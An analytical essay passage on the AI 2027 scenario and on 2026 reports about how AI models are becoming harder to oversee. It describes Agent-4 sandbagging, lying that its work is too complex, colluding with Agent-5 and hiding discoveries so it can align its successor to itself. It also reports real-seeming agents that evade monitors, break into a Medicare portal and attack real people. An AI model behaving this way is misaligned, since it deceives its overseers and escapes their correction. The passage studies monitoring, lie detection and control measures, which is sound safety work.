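Agent-3's reports on Agent-4 are also unreliable, because it doesn't think very carefully about how to give people an accurate picture. Investigators had a similar problem in 2026, when they used AI agents to help analyse the attack on Hugging Face. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), these agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and were too confident. The investigators could check the agents' work against the transcripts, which were mostly in English, whereas OpenBrain's staff would have to check Agent-3's reports against research they can barely follow.

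Compute limits the monitoring of Agent-4 less than a footnote in *AI 2027* suggests. *AI 2027* supposes that OpenBrain uses 1% of its compute for monitoring, with a monitor that needs a tenth as much compute as Agent-4. It calculates that this would cover a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes, the runs through the network that each produce one step of its thinking. That is right only if Agent-4 uses nearly all of OpenBrain's compute. In June, running the AI researchers took 6%, and at that share the same monitor could check every pass with 0.6%. Agent-4 also runs during training, so 1% would probably cover more than a tenth of its passes but not all of them. Even a monitor that checked every pass might not understand Agent-4's thinking.

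The only more capable monitor available to OpenBrain is Agent-4 itself. OpenBrain uses copies of Agent-4 to help supervise the model during training, but this quietly fails. AI 2027 says that a more careful setup might have solved the problem of supervising the supervisors. In the race ending, Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 all monitor Agent-5 by November, but the extra monitors don't improve oversight because Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5.

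### Reasoning that people can't read

Agent-3 and Agent-4 both reason partly in neuralese. Agent-3 can read Agent-4's code but not its thoughts, because Agent-4's neuralese is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people.

A language model is a stack of layers. Information moves up the stack in each pass, and each pass produces one token. Later passes can use what each layer computed in earlier passes, but in an ordinary model, a higher layer's results can reach a lower layer only through the token produced. If reasoning needs more sequential steps than the stack has layers, the model has to write some of it down and read it again. *AI 2027* compares this to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep taking notes.

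These notes are the model's chain of thought, and they hold very little. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries:

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

A token holds about as much information as one of the numbers the network calculates with. The vector that passes between the network's layers contains thousands of such numbers. With 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it could hold 80,000 bits, or nearly 5,000 times as much as a token. In neuralese, the model feeds this vector back to its early layers instead of reducing it to a token first. AI 2027 says this could transmit over 1,000 times more information. These figures are upper limits, and a model might use much less.

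People can read tokens because they are pieces of words, but they can't read the vectors the model thinks in. OpenBrain's researchers have to either ask the model to translate its thoughts, which isn't much use if they suspect it is lying, or study the vectors with limited tools.

When the authors published the story in April 2025, they knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models. They thought this was because it makes training inefficient. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict existing text, and it can practise on all the words at once because it already has the words that come before each one. With neuralese it has to go through them one at a time, since each step depends on a vector from the previous step. The authors expected the benefits to outweigh this inefficiency by April 2027, as techniques improved and companies did more of their training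 after the first stage. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which lists considerations on both sides, says that neuralese is strictly more powerful in the limit, but that nobody had got it to work at scale when the post appeared, despite significant effort.

### What Agent-3 finds anyway

Agent-3 more or less catches Agent-4. It finds that some copies of Agent-4 do better at alignment research when it adds random noise to them. Noise should normally make a model worse. If it helps, the model may have been devoting some of its ability to underperforming on purpose, and the noise disrupted that.

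OpenBrain also has probes, which are simple detectors trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. They can't translate neuralese and they raise false alarms, but they can indicate roughly what a model is thinking about. The probes show that Agent-4 thinks a lot about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.

Suppose OpenBrain's leaders initially think there is a 20% chance that Agent-4 is working against them, and that each of these findings is three times as likely if it is. If the findings are independent, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. If one harmless quirk could explain both, the second finding adds little and the probability is closer to 43%. These invented numbers show how people could disagree about whether the same evidence is alarming or inconclusive.

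Agent-4's good test results don't prove that it is aligned. OpenBrain's safety researchers have deliberately built misaligned models to test their methods. These models stay misaligned through training, and the researchers conclude that they couldn't tell if the same had happened to Agent-4.

*AI 2027* may be optimistic in having Agent-3 find this much. The scenario describes it as "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman by then, and a real company might put less effort into looking than the fictional one does.

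### The case for the breakdown

*AI 2027* tells a story and doesn't set out a formal argument, but its case for why oversight fails in September depends on five premises:

1. Agent-4 produces far more work than people can read.
2. Neither people nor the weaker AIs are good enough at research to judge much of what they do read.
3. Agent-4 reasons in a form that people and the weaker AIs can't read.
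4. OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for its research and its security.
5. Agent-4 has goals of its own, and it has reasons to mislead people about them.

The conclusion is that OpenBrain can't reliably find out what Agent-4 is doing or stop it in time.

The first premise is the least important. If Agent-4 wrote only one report a week, people could read every report and still not know whether its plan for Agent-5 was safe. If Agent-3 were a trustworthy and competent judge, the volume of work would hardly matter, because Agent-3 can read it all. The volume does harm mainly by taking up time that people could have spent learning to understand the research.

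The second premise is closer to essential. Without it, people could inspect the riskiest work closely and leave the rest to Agent-3. They might still miss a single hidden fault, but they could judge the big decisions, such as how to design the next model.

The third premise makes the biggest difference to whether OpenBrain notices that Agent-4 is misaligned. Recognising a bad intention is often much easier than following the work behind it. Someone who knows no chemistry can't check a chemist's experiment, but can understand a written instruction to hide the results from the inspector. *What is neuralese?* makes the same point about AIs: if a model reasons in ordinary language, people and "dumber but more trusted" models can both look for signs that it means harm. If Agent-4 reasoned this way, Agent-3 could be a useful monitor despite being worse at research.

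AI 2027 acknowledges that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason mostly in English that reflects what they are really thinking. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". It also describes how companies might lose this advantage even without neuralese. They might train models to reason in an efficient artificial language, or to write reasoning that looks good, which could make that reasoning a poor guide to what the models are doing.

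The fourth premise affects OpenBrain's ability to investigate and stop Agent-4 more than its ability to notice a problem. Some copies of Agent-4 watch the company's network for suspicious traffic, and others find and fix security weaknesses. OpenBrain gave Agent-4 this job because it is better at hacking than any human and China is trying to steal the company's secrets. Anyone investigating Agent-4 therefore has to rely on systems that Agent-4 protects. OpenBrain could give the job to Agent-3 instead, but the company's defences against China would be weaker.

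The company depends on Agent-4 for explanations too. In the race ending, the weaker AIs can read most of its research, understand some of it and flag some of its lies. When people ask about the flagged lies, Agent-4 pretends that the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing answers. Much of the work really is complicated, so people can't tell whether an answer is confusing because of the subject or because of how Agent-4 explains it.

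Without the fifth premise, people would still lose oversight, but the result might not be a disaster. The first three premises are enough to leave the staff unable to judge the research for themselves. Whether that leads to harm depends mostly on Agent-4's goals. AI 2027 treats these as uncertain and says that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals such AIs would have.

### Speed without misalignment

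Even if Agent-4 had the goals OpenBrain intended, people couldn't keep up with its work if it sped up algorithmic progress fiftyfold. But Agent-4 would try to explain its work clearly, point out where it was unsure, and wait when a decision belonged to people. It would make a year's worth of progress every week, but a researcher can read a good review of a year's work in a field in a day or two. The staff could therefore know the main results, though they would be taking most of them on trust.

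An honest AI can still be wrong, and its copies would share its blind spots. If Agent-4 made a mistake that people took four weeks to find, OpenBrain would have built about four years' worth of research on top of it.

The Agent-4 collective's goals might also change. In *AI 2027*, the collective experiences about a decade of history in two months, which is plenty of time for new ideas to spread among the copies and change. A human organisation can drift far from its founders' intentions in ten years, but people usually have time to notice. At OpenBrain, a safety test from July could be badly out of date by September.

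If Agent-4 were aligned, the staff couldn't be sure of that either. They would see good test results, plausible reports and reasoning they couldn't read, much as they do in the story. An aligned Agent-4 would probably set off fewer alarms, but AI 2027 suggests that a misaligned one might not set off any. OpenBrain needs oversight to find out whether Agent-4 is aligned, even though it could do without oversight if it already knew that it was.

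### Misalignment without speed

In the race ending, Agent-5 is ready about two months after Agent-4 appears. At fifty times the normal pace, that is about eight years of ordinary progress. If Agent-4 had the same goals but thought at human speed, and AI research went at its normal pace, OpenBrain's researchers would have those years to follow up the warning signs, bring in outside experts and develop better ways to read neuralese. Governments would have time to pass laws.

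This would help a great deal, but it wouldn't be enough. Agent-4 would still be a better researcher than any human, its thoughts would be unreadable, and its 300,000 copies would greatly outnumber the staff. It could also wait, so the extra years would be useful only if people spent them learning to understand it, and a company that saw no urgent problem might not.

The misaligned behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face happened slowly enough for people to respond. According to MINT Research's summary of OpenAI's account, monitors reading the agents' chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitors weren't running during the tests. The agents' reasoning was also readable, so neither neuralese nor speed was to blame. If everything in the attack had happened fifty times faster, though, a day's warning would have shrunk to about half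 an hour.

The loss of oversight is so dangerous because the AIs are misaligned. The speed of research mostly reduces the time people have to find and fix the problem, but it also contributes to misalignment indirectly, because OpenBrain trains each new model before it understands the last one.

### Can people still read models' reasoning in late 2026?

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), draws on a literature review and 25 expert interviews. It concludes that current ways of overseeing AIs largely work well, but rely on features that future models might not have, such as reasoning in text and a limited ability to game tests. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in hidden internal states, as Agent-3 does, will replace today's models.

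By December the outlook was worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The institute tests models before release, so it isn't relying only on what the companies say.

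OpenAI has reported the same trend in its models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

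OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This result alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitors missed more. The number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol but the monitors caught 40% of cases instead of 80%. Better behaviour is probably the main explanation, because Astra evaded the monitors mostly when testers told it to, and it also did better on other alignment tests. But OpenBrain's safety team has the same difficulty interpreting Agent-3's apparent honesty. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

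The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make a chain of thought less informative: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text, and some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can improve their control over what they write. The researchers call these imperfect measures, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

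So far, models can't do much reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on questions they had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 got about half right when the questions would take a person about three minutes. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If the trend continues, it will still be under ten minutes in September 2027. Going from three minutes to a full working day would take about seven doublings. Redwood considers its measurements a lower bound. Still, a model that kept to this trend would have to write down most of its reasoning about a long project, which would make it much easier to oversee than Agent-4.

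A change in architecture could break the trend. According to Forkast, Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that scaling up "opaque recurrence", another term for neuralese, could destroy people's ability to monitor chains of thought. Monitors would then have to judge models by their actions alone, as Agent-3 does when it reads Agent-4's code. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions alone would be enough to prevent harm.

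Kokotajlo told the Senate in September 2026 that the "golden era" of reading models' thoughts seemed to be ending, as he had predicted. He was right that this ability is declining, but the decline measured so far comes at least partly from models controlling what they write. It is also much milder than in the story, where people lose access to the reasoning itself.

### Models that recognise tests

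Agent-4 also behaves well in tests because it can distinguish them from its daily work, which is longer and more complex. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is already common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. UK AISI had warned in May that the most advanced models were increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

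The more often models suspect they are being tested, the less testers can infer from their good behaviour about what they would do at work. A model might behave the same way without the suspicion, but testers can't assume this. They know about these suspicions largely because the models write them down, so if a future model mentioned tests less often, it might be less aware of them or might just have stopped saying so.

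Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

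The model's reasoning was misleading even though it was in plain English. A monitor that accepted the explanation would have treated a real attack as a harmless exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it believes the situation isn't real.

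## October 2027: decisions take weeks while research advances by years

The warning about Agent-4 takes weeks to reach anyone outside OpenBrain. In September 2027, Agent-3 reports its findings to the company's alignment researchers, who circulate an internal memo arguing that Agent-4 may be working against them. The evidence is troubling but circumstantial. In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. The leaders are interested but don't want to stop alone while DeepCent is two months behind.

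In October, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas administration officials, company executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of government employees and company leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when the company's employees protest.

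The worried researchers then brief the committee on why OpenBrain should stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests, as a compromise, giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

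*AI 2027* gives only the month of each event, so the time from memo to vote could be from a few days to two months. Even two months would be fast for a government that has to set up a new committee and brief its members, but OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week during that time.

### Converting delay into research progress

The multiplier shows how much research happens while people wait for a decision:

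years of human-pace progress = days of delay × multiplier ÷ 365

The table applies this to a committee that meets weekly, OpenBrain's two-month lead, and an outside review lasting eleven weeks, as one did at a real company in 2026.

| Delay | At 4x (March 2027) | At 10x (June) | At 50x (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week between meetings | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | about 1 year |
| Two-month lead (60 days) | 8 months | 1.6 years | 8.2 years |
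| Eleven-week review (77 days) | 10 months | 2.1 years | 10.5 years |

A committee might hear the evidence one week, ask questions the next and vote in the third. During those three weeks, research would advance by about three months in March and by nearly three years in September. The pace could be even faster in October. If the multiplier rises steadily from 25x in August to 250x in November, it passes 100x in October, and research then advances by more than two years each week.

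A year of human-pace progress means whatever human researchers would have achieved in the next year, which shrinks as the easy improvements run out. In *AI 2027*'s example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 can halve only five to ten more times, and at 50x those halvings would run out after 37 to 73 days. An eleven-week review would last longer than that, so the last part of the 10.5 years given by the formula would produce almost nothing. In September, OpenBrain is similarly close to the limits of what it can do with Agent-4's design, although Agent-5's new design then gives it more room to improve.

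The formula also covers only algorithms, so a week at 50x is worth about half a year of overall progress.

In a normal year of AI progress, customers use the new models and find faults, outside researchers publish studies, and legislators have time to hold hearings. OpenBrain gets a year's worth of better algorithms with only a week's worth of that experience. Even if the table exaggerates how much more capable the AIs become, people's understanding of them still falls behind what OpenBrain has built.

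### How delay favours continuing

The company may replace a model before a committee has finished judging the evidence about it. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 for about six months before Agent-4 arrives, so an eleven-week review that began on Agent-3's first day would leave more than three months to act on the results. Agent-5 follows Agent-4 after only about two months, so the same review of Agent-4 would end after its successor was ready.

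OpenBrain also changes its models between releases. After the vote, it modifies the Spec (its written statement of how its models should behave) and retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Anyone who cites the memo after that is citing tests of an earlier version, and the company can say it has dealt with the problem.

A committee that dismissed all old results as out of date would lose the ones it most needed, because evidence of misalignment should stay relevant longer than evidence of safety. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, so signs that Agent-4 was misaligned in September are a reason to distrust Agent-5 in November. A safety test that Agent-4 passed in September is much weaker evidence about a model with a different architecture.

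As OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks, a pause of any given length uses up a larger share of it. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and a week's halt would use up 4% of the lead. With a two-month lead, it would use up 12%. In AI Futures Project's later scenario, where OpenBrain's strongest competitors are one month behind, it would use up 23%. An eleven-week halt for an outside review would last longer than either the two-month or the one-month lead.

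OpenBrain's lead may be safer than its leaders think. *AI 2027* doesn't specify whether "two months behind" means that DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months ago, or that it would take two months to catch up. In August, DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. If that continued, DeepCent would need about four months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two. It has also lost its last spy at OpenBrain, so it can no longer count on stolen research. But its pace would increase as its own AIs improved. A committee member could still have argued that OpenBrain had time to pause for several weeks, but nobody does in the story's account of the briefings.

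The chief executive's compromise is attractive because members can support it without deciding whether Agent-4 is misaligned. But it leaves most of the problem in place, and a much bolder compromise would too. If the committee halved the speed of research, from 50x to 25x, nearly six months of progress would still happen between weekly meetings. To get back to the March level of four weeks of progress between meetings, it would have to cut the speed by 92%.

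Agent-4 keeps working while the committee deliberates, and it continues if nobody makes a decision. Since April, OpenBrain's general attitude has been that its methods seem to work, so the burden of proof is on anyone who objects. If OpenBrain needed the committee's approval before using each new model, a slow committee would delay the model, and the company's leaders would be the ones asking for a quick decision.

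Some of the options that look too extreme in October needed to begin earlier. In August, American officials discussed a possible treaty with China, but they preferred to increase their lead, and China's overtures led to no agreement. Officials and OpenBrain also agreed to have an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anything suspicious turned up. *AI 2027* doesn't mention anyone proposing to use it when Agent-3 finds red flags a month later. If they had agreed in August on which findings would trigger a shutdown, they wouldn't have had to argue about it in October, when a rival was two months behind.

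### Why a single halt might be enough

A committee can order OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 without understanding its research. A judge can freeze a company's bank accounts before anyone knows whether it committed fraud, and US stock exchanges suspend trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, whatever the reason. On this view, it hardly matters that research moves fifty times faster than the committee, because the committee only has to decide to halt the work and can then take as long as it likes over its other decisions.

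The committee also doesn't need to be certain that Agent-4 is misaligned to justify stopping. If wrongly continuing would be nine times as bad as wrongly stopping, stopping is the better choice when the chance of misalignment is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, perhaps because members think China would use its lead to dominate the world, the chance has to be above 50%. Members can disagree about which mistake is worse without understanding any of Agent-4's work.

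Switching off Agent-4 would also keep the evidence from becoming outdated, because investigators would still be studying the same model a month later.

Pausing Agent-4 wouldn't stop all research, however. The safety team wants to bring back Agent-3, which was speeding up OpenBrain's research 25x in August. At that speed, OpenBrain would still make almost six months of progress every week, using a model that isn't plotting against the company. If OpenBrain stopped AI research altogether, DeepCent would carry on, and the committee would have to defend the halt at every later meeting with less of the lead remaining each time.

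There is a strong case that speed does not decide the committee's vote. The committee meets while it can still switch Agent-4 off, and it hears the right argument, which persuades four of its ten members. They have enough time to reach the right decision, but the majority decides that the drawbacks of stopping are too great.

The speed of research takes away the chance to correct a mistake. In most organisations, a divided committee can reasonably let a project continue, watch it closely and review it in six months. When research moves at 50 times the human pace, six months brings 25 years of progress. Agent-5 arrives about a month after the vote, so a member who votes to wait for better evidence is in practice voting to let Agent-4 build its successor.

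### How long reviews and warnings took in 2026

Real reviews of AI companies have taken longer than the whole crisis in the story. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about eleven weeks, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews and an examination of internal data on benchmarks, compute and headcount. The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

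METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so roughly five months of progress at the old pace took place during the review. A reader in November could still learn a lot from the report. If progress had been fifty times the human pace, its description of the company would have been too outdated to be useful.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed much older models. Anthropic's latest Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers its models pose, came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's review agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early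 warning threshold. The public therefore learned in November that a warning might have been due 113 days earlier, in July.

By then the July models were no longer the newest. On 1 September, METR (2026) had published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic gave it ten business days of access. That is much quicker than eleven weeks, but the assessment was preliminary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic.

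Less thorough reviews of the Risk Report weren't necessarily quick. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report itself and described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, but it came out on 20 October, more than two months after the report. Similarly, in the previous round, METR published its review of a February report on 8 May. These intervals include time reviewers spent on other things and time for Anthropic to check the text, so a determined reviewer could probably work faster.

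Outsiders also start at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than anything the public can use. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. In AI 2027, Congress issues subpoenas only after a leak.

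METR had only six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Kokotajlo complained to the Senate that METR was allowed to investigate only one of several such groups of rogue agents, including one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. METR still produced a detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. A short investigation can be worthwhile if the question is narrow and the records are readable, but with research running at 50x, even six days would bring ten months of progress.

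Another long delay involved no complicated judgement at all. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

- OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs.
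- On 10 September, it emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- Staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

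| Interval in 2026 | Days | Human-pace progress at 50x |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time on site at OpenAI | 6 | 10 months |
| METR's work at Anthropic | 77 | 10.5 years |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 83 | 11.4 years |
| End of the Risk Report's period to METR's review of its R&D section | 113 | 15.5 years |

The last column assumes that people would keep to the same timetable at 50x, which they probably wouldn't. Much of the Medicare delay would be easy to remove. OpenAI took four weeks to send an email about a breach it had already documented, and a phone call to the right official could have saved most of the nine days inside the government. Finding the breach was harder and took up to 54 days, during which no committee could have acted on it.

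Judging research is harder to speed up than passing on a warning. To allow no more than three months of human-pace progress during a review, reviewers would have to finish in 23 days if research ran at 4x human pace, nine days at 10x, and less than two days at 50x.

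## The slowdown ending: oversight recovers when the AIs are made slower and readable

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee hears the same evidence about Agent-4 in October 2027 and votes 6–4 to slow down. Switching two votes would turn one ending into the other. The committee acts partly because of public pressure and partly because it fears that Agent-4 is misaligned. Those who want to race ahead still have a lot of influence, so OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 and then investigates, rather than shutting it down at once.

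### Locking the shared memory

OpenBrain first locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share. The half a million copies, up from 300,000 in September, can no longer exchange vectors that people can't read. They have to send each other English messages on Slack, like human employees.

This partly restores people's ability to see what the AIs are doing. Each copy still thinks in neuralese, but the copies can no longer plot with each other in private. Alexander considered this kind of readability pivotal. Astral Codex Ten points out that when AIs use neuralese, researchers can't read the messages between them or the thoughts of each one.

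There are still too many messages for people to read. If each copy wrote 1,000 words a day, the total would be 500 million words, and OpenBrain's 3,000 employees could read about 360 million if they did nothing else for eight hours. Instead, weaker AIs that are fast enough read all the messages, and the alignment team uses them to look for lies.

The monitors should find it easier to catch lies than to judge Agent-4's research, which Agent-3 couldn't do in September. A monitor that can't tell whether an experiment was well designed can still notice that two copies of Agent-4 describe its result differently. Agent-4 also told many lies before the lock, and its copies now have to invent new lies to protect the old ones, but they can't agree on a story in private.

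The team uses the lies it finds to train a lie detector. OpenBrain already had lie detectors, but they raised so many false alarms that the company ignored them.

### Outside researchers question isolated versions

OpenBrain then vets and brings in several dozen top alignment researchers from outside the company, which multiplies its expertise by five. If 40 people joined, the original team had 10. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, about ten people on the secret project had at least a year's experience working on aligning superhuman AI. Many others had trained and tested weaker models but had only recently started on this problem.

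The newcomers help people judge Agent-4's output because they know the subject and come from different schools of thought. They can't help much by reading more of it, since even the larger team has only one experienced researcher for every 10,000 copies of Agent-4. In May, rather than bringing in such people, OpenBrain had pushed out employees who sympathised with AI safety.

The enlarged team reviews Agent-4's research on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. The researchers isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each one the same questions about this research. All the versions resort to the simplest strategy, claiming that the techniques are too complicated for humans and giving explanations that nobody can follow.

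Agent-4 uses the same excuse in the race ending, where people can't see through it. In the slowdown ending, the questioners are interpretability experts who keep asking about details. The isolated versions of Agent-4 can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict each other.

Suppose each question has five believable false answers and two versions each pick one independently at random. They would tell the same lie on one question 20% of the time, but on five questions in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Real versions would match more often because they are nearly the same model and tend to think alike, as their shared excuse shows.

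Using the new lie detector, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability and has been hiding its discoveries, which it planned to use to align the next model to itself instead of to the Spec. OpenBrain's leaders finally accept this as enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, though *AI 2027* comments that most people would have needed far less. The company brings back older models such as Agent-3.

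People have now used all four abilities that oversight requires. The order in which they recovered these abilities is probably the most useful idea in this ending. The committee needed only suspicion to justify locking the memory, and the lock helped produce the evidence that justified the shutdown. In contrast, the chief executive's compromise in the race ending added monitoring but left the copies' private channel open.

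The investigation also needs some luck. Agent-4's discoveries are complicated but not completely beyond human understanding. If humans couldn't have understood them at all, the experts wouldn't have known what to ask. *AI 2027* doesn't explain how OpenBrain locks the memory and isolates the frozen versions while Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity.

### Safer-1

The larger team can explore dozens of approaches to alignment at once. It puts the most resources into making models "think in English" again. It doesn't train those thoughts to look nice, because that could make the thoughts misleading.

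The result is a new model called Safer-1, which OpenBrain builds on Agent-2's initial training, without the neuralese. Other AIs, called paraphrasers, reword its reasoning, which makes it harder for Safer-1 to hide messages in its choice of words. For large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. A copy that hid something in a plan would therefore risk hiding it from the copy that has to carry out the plan.

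Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trains it in largely the same way as Agent-4. But people can generally understand its chain of thought, so they would soon notice any serious plotting. They can also see exactly how its goals differ from the intended ones.

According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because people working without AI would have little chance of keeping up with such fast research. This seems to conflict with the main text, where the company has already shut down Agent-4. If Agent-4 did help, someone would have to check that it hadn't tampered with its replacement.

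### A year of progress every 2.6 weeks

By October, Agent-4 can speed up AI research 70x. Safer-1 barely reaches 20x, so OpenBrain gives up about 71% of its research speed. The time that Safer-1 needs for a year of algorithmic progress is:

52 weeks ÷ 20 = 2.6 weeks

A 20x multiplier is still very fast. In June, the multiplier was only 10x, and OpenBrain's researchers were already working in shifts and failing to keep up. At 20x, nearly five months of progress happen between a committee's weekly meetings, and more than four years of progress would happen during an eleven-week outside review.

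The lower speed therefore can't be the main reason that oversight recovers. Readable reasoning and Safer-1's level of skill matter more. An AI needs better research taste than any human to exceed about 25x, and Safer-1 is just below that at 20x, so the best people should still be able to judge its choices.

| Model | Date | Multiplier | Time for a year of progress | Who can read its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
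| Agent-4 | October 2027 | 70x | 5 days | nobody at OpenBrain |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20x | 18 days | people |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | about 70x | 5 days | people |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200x | 2 days | Safer-2 |

The figure for Safer-2 is inferred from a note that it roughly matches October's Agent-4. If so, switching to readable reasoning sets OpenBrain back only about three months.

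### How the staff keep up

In this ending, the AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking. *AI 2027* estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. People read the experiment reports and the safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe, then debate them and choose what to do next. OpenBrain needs people for this because it doesn't fully trust the AIs.

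Hundreds more alignment researchers join in December. If 300 people each read two reports a day, the team would cover 600, but each person would know only two first-hand. When one person finds a problem, the rest of the team hears about it through the arguments.

The researchers' task is also narrower than the one the staff faced in June. They only have to find out whether a training method gives a model the goals in the Spec, not follow every improvement in AI. They train Safer-1 in different ways and read its chain of thought to see which of the intended goals took hold. OpenBrain had no reliable way to check this in September, but now the researchers can, so they can learn from experiments that fail.

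After many misaligned attempts, the team produces Safer-2, which is aligned and readable. AI 2027 suggests several methods that might help, including debates between AIs and training that keeps a model from knowing much about its own situation. OpenBrain might also raise alignment training from 1% to 40% of its compute.

The Oversight Committee becomes better informed too. All its members can read the logs of every interaction with the models inside the project, with help from their staff and AI assistants, and the full committee has to approve any change to the Spec. These rules are mainly meant to stop members from using the AIs against each other, but they also mean OpenBrain's managers no longer control what officials see.

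This recovery lasts only a few months. Safer-3 has an advanced architecture like Agent-4's, and people can't read its reasoning, so they rely on Safer-2 to read it for them. By April 2028, Safer-3 has designed Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than any human in every field. The alignment researchers can't hope to keep up, and the technical staff are staring at their screens again, as they were in June 2027. The safety case seems sound and the tests look good, but AIs wrote most of both. Some of the researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

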